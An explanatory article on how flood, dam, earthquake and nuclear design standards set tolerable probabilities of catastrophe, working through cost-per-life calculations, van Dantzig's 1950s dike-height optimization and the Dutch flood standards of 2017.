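# Design standards for rare catastrophes in flood defense, dams, earthquake codes and nuclear plants

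## What a design standard promises, and how to work out its cost per life saved

Governments and professional bodies set design standards that determine how rare a disaster a dike, a dam, a nuclear power plant or an apartment block in an earthquake zone must survive. A standard either specifies the event the structure must withstand or limits its chance of failure. American flood regulation is based largely on floods with a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in any year. Where a failure could kill hundreds or thousands of people, standards often require structures to withstand much rarer events, expected about once in ten thousand years or less often.

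Protection against rare catastrophes costs money every year, and in nearly every year it isn't needed. Risk analysts sometimes treat design standards as evidence of which risks a society accepts and how much it will pay to avoid mass deaths. Some writers on AI safety now use the thresholds in these standards as benchmarks for their own field. Both uses depend on a short calculation that is easy to get wrong, mainly because several different probabilities have similar names.

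### Yearly chances and return periods

The usual measure of rarity is the annual exceedance probability, which is the chance that the water, flood or ground shaking exceeds a given level at least once in a year. The return period is one divided by that probability, so a level with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 has a return period of 10,000 years. These events do not come at regular intervals. *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) page for the public, defines the 100-year flood as one with a 1 in 100 chance in any single year, whatever happened the year before. Elsewhere, USGS says one would expect about 10,000 such floods over a million years.

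Small yearly chances add up over a lifetime. If the years are independent, the chance that a flood level is exceeded at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the yearly chance. For the 10,000-year level, p is 1/10,000, so someone who lives beside a river for 80 years has a 1 − 0.9999⁸⁰ chance of seeing it exceeded, which is about 0.8%, or 1 in 125. For the 100-year flood, the chance is 55%.

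Hydrologists estimate the chance of rare floods from the highest flow in each year at a river gauge, but these records cover only a century or so, so they have to extrapolate to a 1-in-10,000-year flood. The guide to the Dutch standards by ENW, the Dutch Expertise Network for Flood Protection, therefore treats the probability of flooding as a degree of belief, given what engineers know, and not as a physical property of the dike. In the guide's example, engineers think a breach of a new dam is much less likely once the reservoir has filled and the dam has held, although the dam itself is the same. A new soil survey can likewise change a dike's "1 in 10,000" probability of flooding, and with it any cost per life saved calculated from that number.

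### Four probabilities that people confuse

A rule for a town behind a dike could limit the yearly chance that the water exceeds the level the dike was designed for, that the dike gives way, that a flood kills a given resident, or that a flood kills many residents at once. These chances can differ by a factor of a hundred or more in the same town.

A design-basis event is the event that a structure or plant must by rule withstand. Its probability differs from the failure probability, which is the yearly chance that the structure fails from any cause. A dike can fail when the water is well below its design level, because water has found a path through the soil underneath, or hold above that level because the builders left a margin. According to ENW, the Delta Commission, which advised the Dutch government on flood protection, calculated in the 1960s that a 1 in 125,000 yearly chance of flooding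 was appropriate for the dikes around South Holland. The rule instead required the dikes to withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in any year. ENW estimates that the yearly chance of flooding behind dikes built to that rule is below 1 in 10,000, and possibly near 1 in 100,000.

To estimate a failure probability, engineers break the failure into steps. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), which cover 360 dams and dikes in the western United States, multiply the yearly chance of the load by the chance of each later step, given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a flood has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, it starts erosion under the dam one time in five, and the erosion causes a breach one time in ten. The yearly chance of failure by this route is then 1 in 50,000. The Bureau's analysts do the same for the other routes and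 usually add the results, which can count some failures twice.

Individual risk is the yearly chance that the hazard kills one person at a given place. ENW calculates it for land behind a dike as

individual risk = probability of flooding × mortality × (1 − evacuation fraction),

where mortality is the chance that a person caught by the flood dies, and the evacuation fraction is the share of residents who leave beforehand. Mortality has historically been around 0.01, but it can reach 0.1 in a small, deep polder (drained land below the level of the surrounding water) that fills quickly. If such a polder floods with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and nobody gets out, each resident faces a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. If 90% get out, the average risk falls to 1 in 100,000, with no change to the dike.

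None of this depends on how many people live in the polder, but societal risk does, because it is the yearly chance of accidents that kill many people at once. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in an online engineering textbook, compares a system that has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year and would kill one person with a system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would kill a hundred. The expected deaths, which are deaths multiplied by probability, are 0.01 a year for both, but only the second system can cause a disaster. The chapter also gives a more memorable but less exact example about cars. A defect with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 per car of killing someone would cause 0.01 deaths a year among 1,000 cars and 100 among 10 million. The larger total would alarm the public, but the deaths would happen one at a time, so the example doesn't show the risk of a single large accident.

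Analysts show societal risk on an FN curve, which plots the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people against N. For example, a plant might have three possible accidents: one that kills 10 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 100, one that kills 100 and has a chance of 1 in 1,000, and one that kills 1,000 and has a chance of 1 in 10,000. All three kill at least 10 people, so the curve starts at 10 deaths with a yearly frequency of 0.0111, or about 1 in 90. It drops to about 1 in 900 at 100 deaths and to 1 in 10,000 at 1,000 deaths.

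A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph. In 2001, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set one point on such a limit. It classes an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this number on a precedent rather than a calculation of costs. Ministers had judged the risk from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames to be just tolerable after improvements, and HSE generalized from that judgment. It warned that the criterion might not suit a hazard such as a burst dam. There is a separate dispute about how steeply the limit should fall as N grows, because people disagree about whether a thousand deaths in one accident are worse than the same number spread over many accidents.

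### What a small reduction in risk is worth

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total people would pay for small risk reductions that add up to one expected death avoided. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year, the group would pay $14.2 million and could expect one fewer death. The US Department of Transportation's current guidance, *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), uses this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The cost-benefit analysis behind the Dutch flood standards of 2017 used €6.7 million. HSE's benchmark in 2001 was about £1 million, which HSE said was neither the worth of any actual person's life nor suitable compensation for losing it.

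Cost per life saved is the cost of a measure, usually less the property damage it averts, divided by the expected deaths it averts. VSL is what people would pay for safety. The American dam regulator, FERC (2020), lists the two as separate terms, and HSE writes that they might reasonably be very different. Analysts compare a measure's cost per life saved with the VSL. A dike improvement that costs $3 million per life saved is cheap compared with the American VSL, while one that costs $300 million is hard to defend by the lives it saves alone.

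British safety law requires employers to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They must keep reducing a risk even when doing so costs more than it is worth, until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In 2001 HSE combined this duty with two guideline boundaries for individual risk. It regarded a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for the public, or 1 in 1,000 for workers, as unacceptable in all but exceptional cases, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

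HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples for new staff. In HSE's view, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously out of proportion, and spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously in proportion. The second verdict depends on the probability of the explosion, which HSE does not give. Suppose the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000 and the equipment removes it for 30 years. The £1 million then averts an expected 0.045 deaths, which works out at about £22 million per death averted, before counting the avoided damage to the plant. Whether that is proportionate depends on the disproportion factor, the multiple of a measure's benefit that its cost must exceed before the regulator accepts that the employer can leave it out.

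### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a coastal town can build a barrier that costs $10 million a year. The barrier would cut the yearly chance of a flood that kills 1,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

Expected deaths are 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 a year without the barrier and 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 a year with it. The barrier saves an expected 0.9 lives a year, and $10 million divided by 0.9 is about $11 million per life.

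If the flood would also destroy $5 billion of property, the barrier averts an expected loss of $5 billion × (1/1,000 − 1/10,000), or $4.5 million a year. Subtracting this leaves a net cost of $5.5 million a year, or about $6 million per life. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, HSE also tells analysts to subtract savings unrelated to health and safety from the cost. Here the subtraction cuts the cost per life by nearly half, so a published cost per life means little unless the reader knows whether it is net of such savings.

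The $10 million a year also depends on the choice of discount rate, because towns pay for barriers mostly at the start. An outlay of $235 million, spread over 50 years at the 3.5% rate that HSE takes from the British Treasury, comes to about $10 million a year. At the 5.5% rate in the Dutch analysis, it comes to almost $14 million, and the net cost per life rises from $6 million to more than $10 million. HSE discounts the safety benefits at a lower effective rate, 1.5%, reasoning that people value safety more as they grow richer. This lowers the cost per life.

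### Why the last step counts

Suppose the town can spend another $10 million a year on a second barrier that cuts the chance of the flood from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

| | Yearly chance of the flood | Cost per year | Expected lives saved per year | Property loss averted per year | Net cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First barrier | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | 0.9 | $4.5 million | $6 million |
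| Second barrier | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | 0.09 | $0.45 million | $106 million |
| Both together | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 | $20 million | 0.99 | $4.95 million | $15 million |

Each barrier makes the flood ten times rarer for the same money, but the first leaves few expected deaths for the second to prevent. The second barrier prevents only 0.09 expected deaths a year, at $106 million each. This is the marginal cost, the cost per life saved of the last increment alone. It is the relevant figure for judging what a rule-maker was willing to pay, because the town could have stopped after one barrier. The average for the pair is $15 million, close to the American VSL, and someone who saw only that figure would wrongly conclude that the town had paid an ordinary price for safety.

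Even so, it gives a range rather than a single price. A town that builds both barriers has shown that it will pay at least $106 million per life, if it knew the figures and was free to stop after the first. A town that builds only the first has accepted $6 million and turned down $106 million, so its limit lies between the two. The range would be much narrower if the town could have bought protection a few inches at a time. Economists call this way of inferring what people value from what they choose and pay for "revealed preference." The inference fails if the rule-maker copied an older rule or picked a round number without looking at the cost.

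In the Dutch cost-benefit analysis, analysts instead start with a value per death and look for the level of protection that minimizes the combined cost of the investment and the remaining risk. This approach goes back to the mathematician David van Dantzig's formula for the height of a dike. At that level, the last euro spent on the dike removes one euro of expected loss, so the marginal net cost per life equals the value the analysts entered. The method can produce a very strict standard because the land behind the dike is full of expensive property, even when the value per death is not unusual.

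### What rule-makers limit in each field

The standards for dikes, dams, buildings and reactors limit different things, so they can't be quickly ranked by strictness. For dikes, Dutch law starts from individual risk. The traditional rule for a large dam requires it to survive the probable maximum flood, the largest flood that hydrologists judge physically possible at the site, without assigning that flood a probability. The Bureau of Reclamation instead uses the yearly chance of failure and the expected deaths per year, and takes no position on what risk society should accept. American engineers base the earthquake standard for new buildings on the chance of collapse, aiming for 1% over 50 years in most places. For nuclear plants, HSE's boundary of 1 in 10,000 applies to the individual member of the public, though HSE notes that its upper limits "rarely bite" because most industries do much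 better.

A standard is also a target, and existing structures may fall short of it. The Delta Programme, the Dutch government's flood-protection plan, reports that most of the country's primary flood defenses do not yet meet the standards and aims for all of them to comply by 2050.

| Field | What the rule limits | Yearly probability | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood defenses, Netherlands | Individual risk of death behind the dikes | 1 in 100,000 | Dutch parliament, in the Water Act (since 2024 part of the Environment Act) |
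| Large dams, traditional rule | Failure in the probable maximum flood | None attached | Dam-safety regulators in the United States and elsewhere |
| New buildings in earthquake zones, United States | Collapse of an ordinary building | About 1 in 5,000 | American Society of Civil Engineers, whose standard local building codes adopt |
| Nuclear plants, Britain | Individual risk of death for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000, as the upper limit of what is tolerable | HSE |

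## How van Dantzig calculated the best height for a dike

On February 1, 1953, a storm surge broke through the dikes of the southwestern Netherlands. At Hook of Holland, where Rotterdam's shipping channel meets the sea, the water rose to 3.85 meters above NAP, the Dutch reference level, which is about mean sea level. The previous record there, from 1894, was 3.28 meters. The Dutch statistics office counted 1,835 deaths, and more than 72,000 people had to leave their homes. The mathematician David van Dantzig (1956) put the economic loss at 1.5 to 2 billion guilders in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*.

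On February 18 the Dutch transport minister set up the Delta Commission (Deltacommissie) to advise on how to prevent another such disaster. Its members were mostly hydraulic engineers. They worried most about Central Holland, the low land around Rotterdam, The Hague and Amsterdam, where about 4 million people lived and worked. The area had narrowly escaped in 1953, when dikes along one of its rivers began to give way and it took an enormous effort to hold them.

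Until a few decades earlier, Dutch engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. The Commission wanted to plan for the floods that could happen, and to give each region a degree of protection that made economic and social sense. It asked for help from the Mathematical Center in Amsterdam, where van Dantzig headed the statistics department. He advised the Commission but was never a member. In October 1953 one of its members, the engineer J. Th. Thijsse, asked him to work out the best height for a dike, given the cost of building it, the damage a flood would do and how often the sea reaches each level. Van Dantzig had a provisional answer by December.

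### Extrapolating from the recorded tides

He first needed the chance of floods that nobody had seen. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder had plotted the high tides recorded at Hook of Holland from 1888 to 1937 on logarithmic paper and found that they lay very close to a straight line. On such a line, each equal step up in height divides the yearly chance by the same factor. Van Dantzig's colleagues redid the estimate with a group of storms that had followed similar paths, and arrived at

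h = 2.03 − 0.75 log p,

where h is the height in meters, p is the annual exceedance probability and the logarithm is to base 10. Every 75 centimeters makes a flood ten times rarer, and every 23 centimeters makes it twice as rare. For a yearly chance of 1 in 100, log p is −2 and the level is 3.53 meters. For 1 in 10,000, log p is −4 and the level is 5.03 meters. The 1953 flood comes out at about 1 in 270.

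The last part of that line is based on almost no data. From 1888 through 1956, the water at Hook of Holland rose above 2.20 meters 70 times, 3.00 meters four times and 3.80 meters once. Van Dantzig wrote that there were "no grounds to assume that this extrapolation will hold in the long run." He used it because there were no reliable measurements from before 1888. In theory, friction would make the very highest floods rarer than the line implied, but the highest floods on record had been higher than the line predicted. He also tried two other standard distributions. One fitted badly, and the other, which used only the highest tide of each year, relied on much less data and did no better.

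His later contribution to the Commission's work, in the Mathematisch Centrum's *Rapport Delta Commissie 3* (1960), gives a rough measure of the uncertainty. By then his best estimate of the 10,000-year level was 5.1 meters, and he thought it unlikely to be below 4.9 or above 5.5. On his revised line, a level 78 centimeters higher is a tenth as likely to be exceeded in a given year. The yearly chance that the sea exceeds 5.1 meters could therefore be anything from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 18,000.

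### The height with the lowest total cost

Van Dantzig began with a simplified polder. Its dikes hold as long as the sea stays below a critical level and break as soon as the sea exceeds it. A break destroys everything in the polder, which has a total value V, including indirect losses such as lost production. The present critical level has a yearly chance p₀ of being exceeded. If engineers raise it by X meters, the chance falls to

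p₀ e^(−αX),

where α measures how quickly floods become rarer with height. On the fitted line it is about 3.07 per meter.

Van Dantzig estimated the cost of raising the dikes by X meters as I₀ + kX, where I₀ is the fixed cost of starting work and k is the cost of each further meter. The cost per meter rises with height, because a higher dike needs a broader base, but he found that this linear formula was close enough for Central Holland.

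The remaining floods cost money too. The expected loss in any year is the chance of a flood times the value destroyed, or p₀V e^(−αX). Van Dantzig imagined a fund, set aside today, whose interest would cover that loss every year forever. At a yearly interest rate r, the fund must hold p₀V e^(−αX)/r. The total cost of a heightening X is therefore

I₀ + kX + p₀V e^(−αX)/r.

The second term grows steadily with X, while the third shrinks, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The total is lowest where one more centimeter of dike costs exactly as much as the expected loss it removes. Setting the derivative to zero gives

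k = αp₀V e^(−αX)/r,

and solving for X gives the best heightening:

X = (1/α) ln(αp₀V/(rk)).

Putting this X back into p₀ e^(−αX) gives the best yearly chance of a flood:

p* = rk/(αV).

The best probability of flooding does not depend on the starting chance p₀. A polder with poor dikes needs more work than one with good dikes, but both should end up equally safe if the other quantities are the same. The best probability is inversely proportional to the value protected, so doubling the value halves the probability. The standard should also be stricter where dikes are cheap or interest rates are low. Because of the fixed cost I₀, a government must still check that the best heightening costs less in total than leaving the dikes alone.

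In 1960 van Dantzig also calculated the cost of missing the best height. Building 46 centimeters too high wastes as much money as 21 centimeters of dike would cost. Building 46 centimeters too low costs as much as 53 centimeters, because the expected flood losses rise faster than the savings on construction. Someone unsure of the inputs should therefore err on the high side.

### Growing wealth and sinking land

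Two of these simplifications don't hold over the life of a dike. The first is that V stays constant. The economist Jan Tinbergen, who joined the Commission in 1954, estimated that national wealth was growing by 1.5% to 2.5% a year, against an interest rate of 3.5% to 4.5%. If the value of the property behind the dike grows as fast as national wealth, future losses grow while interest discounts them, so only the difference between the two rates matters. Van Dantzig called this difference the reduced interest rate. Using 2% instead of 4% halves the best probability. He still assumed that later generations would restore the dike to its original height but never raise it further as the country grew richer. The economist Carel Eijgenraam later corrected this assumption.

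The second was the ground. The Netherlands is slowly sinking, the sea is rising, and the crown of a dike settles toward its foot. Van Dantzig put the combined effect at 0.7 meters a century and admitted that this number was very uncertain. With α at 2.6, a dike that loses 0.7 meters becomes six times as likely to flood. He assumed that the Dutch would restore the lost height every T years. The best heightening then becomes X = (1/α) ln C, with

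C = [αp₀V/((r′ − β)k)] × [1 − e^(−(r′ − β)T)]/[1 − e^(−r′T)],

where r′ is the reduced interest rate and β is the yearly rate at which sinking raises the chance of a flood, equal to α times the meters lost per year. If the land doesn't sink, β is zero, the second fraction equals one, and the formula is the same as before with r′ in place of r.

### A cautious case

Van Dantzig knew most of these quantities only roughly, so he also did the calculation with every quantity set to its worst realistic value.

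| Quantity | Cautious value |
|---|---|
| Steepness of the flood curve, α | 2.6 per meter |
| Present critical level and its yearly chance, p₀ | 4.25 meters, 0.0038 |
| Value in the polder, V | 10 billion guilders, doubled to 20 billion |
| Cost of heightening, k | 42 million guilders per meter |
| Reduced interest rate, r′ | 2% a year |
| Sinking | 1 meter a century |
| Time between restorations, T | 75 years |

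Without doubling the value or allowing for sinking land, αp₀V/(r′k) is about 118. Its natural logarithm is 4.77, and dividing by 2.6 gives a heightening of 1.83 meters, to a critical level of 6.08 meters. Doubling the value adds 27 centimeters and allowing for sinking adds another 34, bringing the level to 6.69 meters. Van Dantzig's published result is 6.73 meters. The 4-centimeter difference may come from his rounding. He called this combination of assumptions rather pessimistic and concluded that roughly 6 meters would be safe enough.

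On the cautious curve, a critical level of 6.69 meters has a yearly chance of about 1 in 150,000 just after the works, rising to 1 in 21,000 when the next restoration is due. On the line his colleagues had fitted to the tides, the same level has a chance of 1 in 1.6 million. Engineers can build to a height with some confidence even though its probability is uncertain by a factor of ten.

Van Dantzig had doubts about the economics as well. No market sets an interest rate for investments that last centuries, and he found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on the rate at one haphazardly chosen moment. He also questioned using expected losses at all. An insurer can rely on averages because it covers many similar risks, but the Netherlands has only one Central Holland. He kept the method mainly because it was simple.

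### Lives and "control"

So far V includes only property and economic losses. Van Dantzig discussed loss of life in the last section of his paper. He noted that Sir William Petty, the seventeenth-century English economist, had valued a life at £69, but that most modern statisticians were reluctant to measure lives and goods on the same scale. Even so, the possible deaths ought to justify making the dike somewhat higher, and someone had to decide how much higher.

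Van Dantzig first considered using what the state already paid to save lives, for instance by removing unguarded railway crossings or preventing factory accidents. He rejected this early form of revealed preference because the amounts varied greatly. The state spent very large sums per life in the few cases that caught the public imagination and refused small sums that would have saved many lives elsewhere. He thought an average of such decisions was a poor guide for a deliberate one. He wanted a figure that people could defend as desirable and apply to later cases, but he had no way to derive it.

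He then tried doubling the material losses, "just to try a figure," and calculated that in 1953 this would have meant about 100,000 guilders per life. He thought this was far more than people would accept as a general norm. His arithmetic appears to be wrong by a factor of ten, since dividing 1.5 to 2 billion guilders by 1,800 deaths gives between 830,000 and 1.1 million guilders per life. The higher figure makes his objection stronger.

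Van Dantzig wrote that any lower, acceptable sum per life would raise the dikes by a barely perceptible amount, which was technically impossible and emotionally unacceptable. At 100,000 guilders each, the 1,800 lives lost in 1953 come to 180 million guilders, roughly a tenth of the material loss. Increasing V by a tenth in his formula adds only about 4 centimeters to the dike. He considered counting what parents and teachers had "invested" in each person through food, care and schooling, but this was hard to compute and left out the emotional side.

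The calculation left out more than the loss of life. A flood could be so large that the country lacked the means to reclaim the land, and beyond that point the loss would jump. In the extreme case, the nation could not continue. The calculation also left out what van Dantzig called the value of control. Given the choice between spending a million guilders on dikes and losing a million in a flood, anyone would rather build, and would probably pay several times the loss to avoid it. A flood brings disorder, disease and shock, and it may come when the country is least prepared, such as during a war, so there is reason to pay more than the expected loss regardless of the number of deaths.

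In the end he proposed multiplying V by a single factor, chosen "more or less arbitrarily," to cover both human life and control. Scientists could not derive this factor from mathematics, statistics or economics, and he wrote that the responsible authorities should set it instead. The factor of 2 in the cautious case is his example of such a choice.

Because the factor multiplies the value of property, the amount it implies per life varies from polder to polder. Suppose two polders hold equal property, and a flood would kill 1,000 people in one and 10,000 in the other. Doubling V adds the same sum to both, which is ten times as much per life in the first polder as in the second.

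The factor also has little effect on the height of the dike. Since X depends on the logarithm of V, doubling V always adds ln 2/α to the height. With α at 2.6, this is 27 centimeters, which costs about 11 million guilders at 42 million per meter. Multiplying V by ten would add only 89 centimeters.

Other inputs change the height just as much. Halving the cost per meter also adds 27 centimeters. Replacing the cautious estimate of 2.6 for α with the fitted line's 3.07 lowers the dike by 26 centimeters, so a different reading of the tide records can cancel the whole allowance for life and control. We can therefore infer very little from a dike's height about the value its builders placed on a life.

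### How 1 in 10,000 became the standard

This calculation produced the stricter figure of 1 in 125,000, which the Dutch rule did not adopt. In his 1960 contribution, van Dantzig found a best level of around 6 meters for the southern dikes of Central Holland, with a yearly chance of 8 in a million. *Optimization Example*, another chapter of TU Delft's online textbook, lists inputs that lead to the same probability: 24.2 billion guilders at stake, a reduced interest rate of 1.5%, 40.1 million guilders per meter, and an α of about 3. Entering these in p* = rk/(αV) gives 8.2 in a million, at a height of 5.83 meters.

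TU Delft attributes the choice of 1 in 10,000 to "later political discussions." In its final report, delivered in December 1960 according to the Nationaal Archief, the Delta Commission instead described starting with a height and attaching the probability afterward.

The Commission first asked how much worse the 1953 storm could have been. The water at Hook of Holland had reached 3.85 meters, made up of an ordinary high tide of 0.81 meters and 3.04 meters added by the storm. Two weeks earlier, the tide would have been 0.44 meters higher. The storm's effect had peaked at 3.25 meters a few hours before high tide. If that peak had coincided with the higher tide, the water would have reached about 4.5 meters. The Dutch meteorological institute calculated that a storm that lasted longer or took a slightly different path could raise the water even more, and that a storm effect of over 5 meters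 was not impossible. The Commission therefore took 5 meters as its starting point, without considering the cost of dikes.

The Commission asked only afterward how often the sea would reach that level. It conceded that the records allowed many different lines above 3 meters. After consulting the Mathematical Center and the national water authority, it settled on a "working line" on which 5 meters has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. The Center's further research pointed to a somewhat higher level for that probability, but its statisticians eventually called 5 meters on the low side but "not entirely unacceptable" as an estimate. The Commission had already introduced the 10,000-year level as its basis for design in its interim advice of October 1955.

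The round number was still a large improvement in safety. A government committee that began work in 1939 had settled on levels with about a 20% chance of being exceeded in a century, or roughly 1 in 500 a year. The Commission's standard allowed only a 1% chance in a century.

Van Dantzig accepted that this made the risk tolerable but warned against treating it as negligible. Over 50 years, there is still a 0.5% chance that the water will exceed the design level. He pointed out that parents had their children vaccinated against polio when the yearly chance of the disease was only about 0.08%.

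The two figures differ partly because one is a probability of failure and the other is the probability of a design-basis event. A dike with a good margin might hold against water most of a meter above its design level, so the Commission could have come close to van Dantzig's optimum without aiming for it. But the dikes may not have that margin. TU Delft reports that later risk analyses found most Dutch dike systems more likely to fail than their design levels implied, because of weaknesses in the soil. Some river dikes built for a flood with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,250 had a failure probability of around 1 in 100.

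Anyone who wants to infer values from the standard needs to know how the Commission chose it. If the Commission had arrived at 1 in 10,000 by minimizing costs with the TU Delft inputs, the formula would imply that everything behind the dikes of South Holland, including lives, was worth about 2 billion guilders. The Commission's advisers actually used a figure about 12 times as large.

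## The Dutch flood standards of 2017

The Delta Commission had an economic calculation only for Central Holland. It set standards for the rest of the coast by comparing potential flood damage there with that in Central Holland, without considering the cost of the dikes. In 1993, a different committee set the standard for the big rivers at 1 in 1,250 a year. It did not consider anything stricter, because earlier dike works had done so much harm to the river landscape. In *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, the economist Jarl Kind concluded that neither the coastal nor the river standards were based on a sound cost-benefit analysis.

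In 1995 the rivers rose to the crests of the dikes. The authorities evacuated more than 250,000 people, but the dikes held. The government later planned €2.2 billion of works along the rivers and asked CPB, its economic policy bureau, to weigh the costs and benefits. Carel Eijgenraam, who led that study, discovered that van Dantzig's solution fails in a growing economy. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam, Kind, Bak and colleagues, 2014) describes how his correction led to a new calculation for the whole country.

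### Why the probability of flooding has to keep falling

Van Dantzig had assumed that each generation would restore the dike to the same probability of flooding. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, called this solution "both incomplete and wrong." It was incomplete because it gave the size of a heightening but not the best time to build it, and wrong because flood damage grows with the economy.

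Suppose a flood has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would cause €10 billion of damage. The expected loss is €1 million a year. If the economy grows by 2% a year, the damage doubles in 35 years, and a dike restored to a flood probability of 1 in 10,000 then leaves an expected loss of €2 million a year. Another centimeter of height costs about the same as before but removes twice as much expected loss, so it pays to build higher. Eijgenraam's solution keeps the expected yearly loss between two fixed bounds, so the probability of flooding must fall about as fast as the damage grows.

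Between two heightenings, the expected loss grows at a yearly rate of

β = αη + γ,

where α is the steepness of the flood curve, η is the yearly rise of the water relative to the land, and γ is the growth rate of the damage. With the α of 3.07 per meter that van Dantzig's colleagues fitted, his 0.7 meters of sinking and sea-level rise a century, and growth of 2% a year, β is about 4.1%.

Because each project has fixed costs, raising a dike by a large amount once in a while is cheaper than raising it a little every year. If a heightening cuts the expected loss to a tenth of its upper bound, the loss takes about 55 years to climb back at 4.1% a year. By then the damage from a flood has tripled, so the probability that triggers the next heightening is only a third of the one that triggered the last. On a graph, the probability of flooding is a saw-tooth line that climbs slowly, drops sharply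 with each heightening, and drifts downward over the decades.

The best moment to build depends on the cost of waiting. Postponing the work for a year saves a year's interest on the investment but leaves the polder with the higher risk for another year. The work is due when the two are equal:

s − S = δI,

where s and S are the expected yearly losses just before and just after the heightening, I is its cost and δ is the discount rate. The usual test of a public project, whether its total benefits exceed its total costs, can't settle this. The benefits of a higher dike keep growing, so the project can pass that test long before it is due.

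### The middle probability

A legal standard is a single number, and the saw-tooth line offers a whole range. Eijgenraam (2009), in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, proposed a value between the two bounds, which he called the middle probability. It is roughly the yearly cost of a standard investment divided by the damage from a flood. In the version that Eijgenraam and his colleagues later recommended, it is the logarithmic mean of the two losses, (s − S)/ln(s/S), divided by the damage V. For a heightening that makes floods ten times rarer, this gives approximately

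middle probability = δI/(V ln 10).

Eijgenraam preferred the middle probability to either bound for two reasons. The bounds depend heavily on how costs divide into fixed and variable parts, which is hard to estimate, while the middle depends mostly on average cost. The middle also leaves time to act. Big Dutch flood works have taken 20 years or more, and a dike that passes the middle probability typically has about 20 years (23 in the example above) before it reaches the upper bound.

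A dike can therefore fall short of such a standard for years even if no one has neglected it. Kind warns that the middle probability works as a legal standard only if policymakers accept such shortfalls and treat them as the signal to start planning.

### Kind's calculation for the whole country

Kind led the cost-benefit analysis at Deltares, a Dutch research institute for water and the subsurface. His team drew on more than 600 simulated floods, which showed where the water would go after a breach and how deep it would be. They estimated costs for 652 sections of dike, averaging 5 kilometers each, at 20 heights. They then used a model to find the sequence of heightenings with the lowest total cost over 300 years, at a discount rate of 5.5%. Because the government wanted standards that would last until 2050, Kind calculated them for that year, by which time the damage from a flood would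 have roughly doubled in most areas.

In most areas, the best heightening was close to the one that makes floods ten times rarer. With a 5.5% discount rate, the formula for the middle probability then gives a best return period of about 42 times the damage divided by the cost of that heightening (ln 10/0.055 is 41.9). Kind fitted a line to the model's results for 73 areas and found a multiple of 38.

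| Area | Damage in 2050 | Cost of making floods ten times rarer | Damage ÷ cost | Standard by the rule of 38 | Standard from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-3, near Rotterdam | €75.1 billion | €348 million | 216 | 1 in 8,200 | 1 in 13,700 |
| 43, Betuwe, between the Rhine branches | €70.8 billion | €850 million | 83 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 50, Zutphen, on the IJssel | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 189 | 1 in 7,200 | 1 in 8,700 |

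The rule's results are within a fifth of the model's for the Betuwe and Zutphen. For 14-3 the rule is much too lax, so it works better for ranking areas than for setting any one standard. It shows that Zutphen should have a much stricter standard than the Betuwe, even though a flood there would do less than a tenth of the damage, because Zutphen's dikes are short and cheap to raise. The most extreme case is the Rhine side of the Gelderse Vallei, where making floods ten times rarer would cost €14 million and a flood in 2050 would cost €58 billion. The model's best flood probability there is 1 in 159,600.

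Kind's results nearly reversed the old pattern, in which the coast had the strictest standards and the rivers the laxest. Damage depends on how deep the flood is, and along the Rhine and Meuse the water can stand 4 to 5 meters deep, while coastal floods are mostly shallower and cover less ground. Policymakers had assumed that land far below sea level was in the most danger. For the central part of those rivers, the best standards were mostly between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000. In much of the north and southwest, the existing standards looked stricter than necessary.

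The individual numbers are much less certain than the pattern. Kind's colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times with inputs drawn from probability distributions. For a best estimate of 1 in 2,000, the 80% confidence interval ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. Most of that uncertainty came from the damage a flood would do in 2050. *Optimal Flood Protection in an Uncertain World* (Prins, van der Ploeg and van den Bremer, 2025) finds that uncertainty about flood damage always justifies more protection. Uncertainty about sea-level rise does too, but its effect stays small for several decades.

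### What the deaths add

To value deaths, Kind used a survey in which researchers from the Free University in Amsterdam asked households to choose between levels of flood risk and payments. The survey gave a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about €7 million, and values of €100,000 for a serious injury and €2,500 a person for the stress and inconvenience of an evacuation.

Eijgenraam and his colleagues give the value of a statistical life for floods as about €6 million, compared with €2.5 million for road safety. They attribute the gap to people's lack of control over flood protection and their belief that it is the government's job. The Dutch analysis therefore used an unusually high value for a flood death, but that value came from a survey of what people said they would pay, not from a standard the government had chosen.

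Intangible harms, including deaths, made up about 30% of total damage on average. The optimal flood probability is inversely proportional to the damage, so leaving out these harms would multiply that probability by 1/0.7, or 1.43. A standard of 1 in 10,000 would relax to 1 in 7,000. At Hook of Holland, where raising the dike by 75 centimeters makes floods ten times rarer, this would lower the required height by about 12 centimeters. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the standard.

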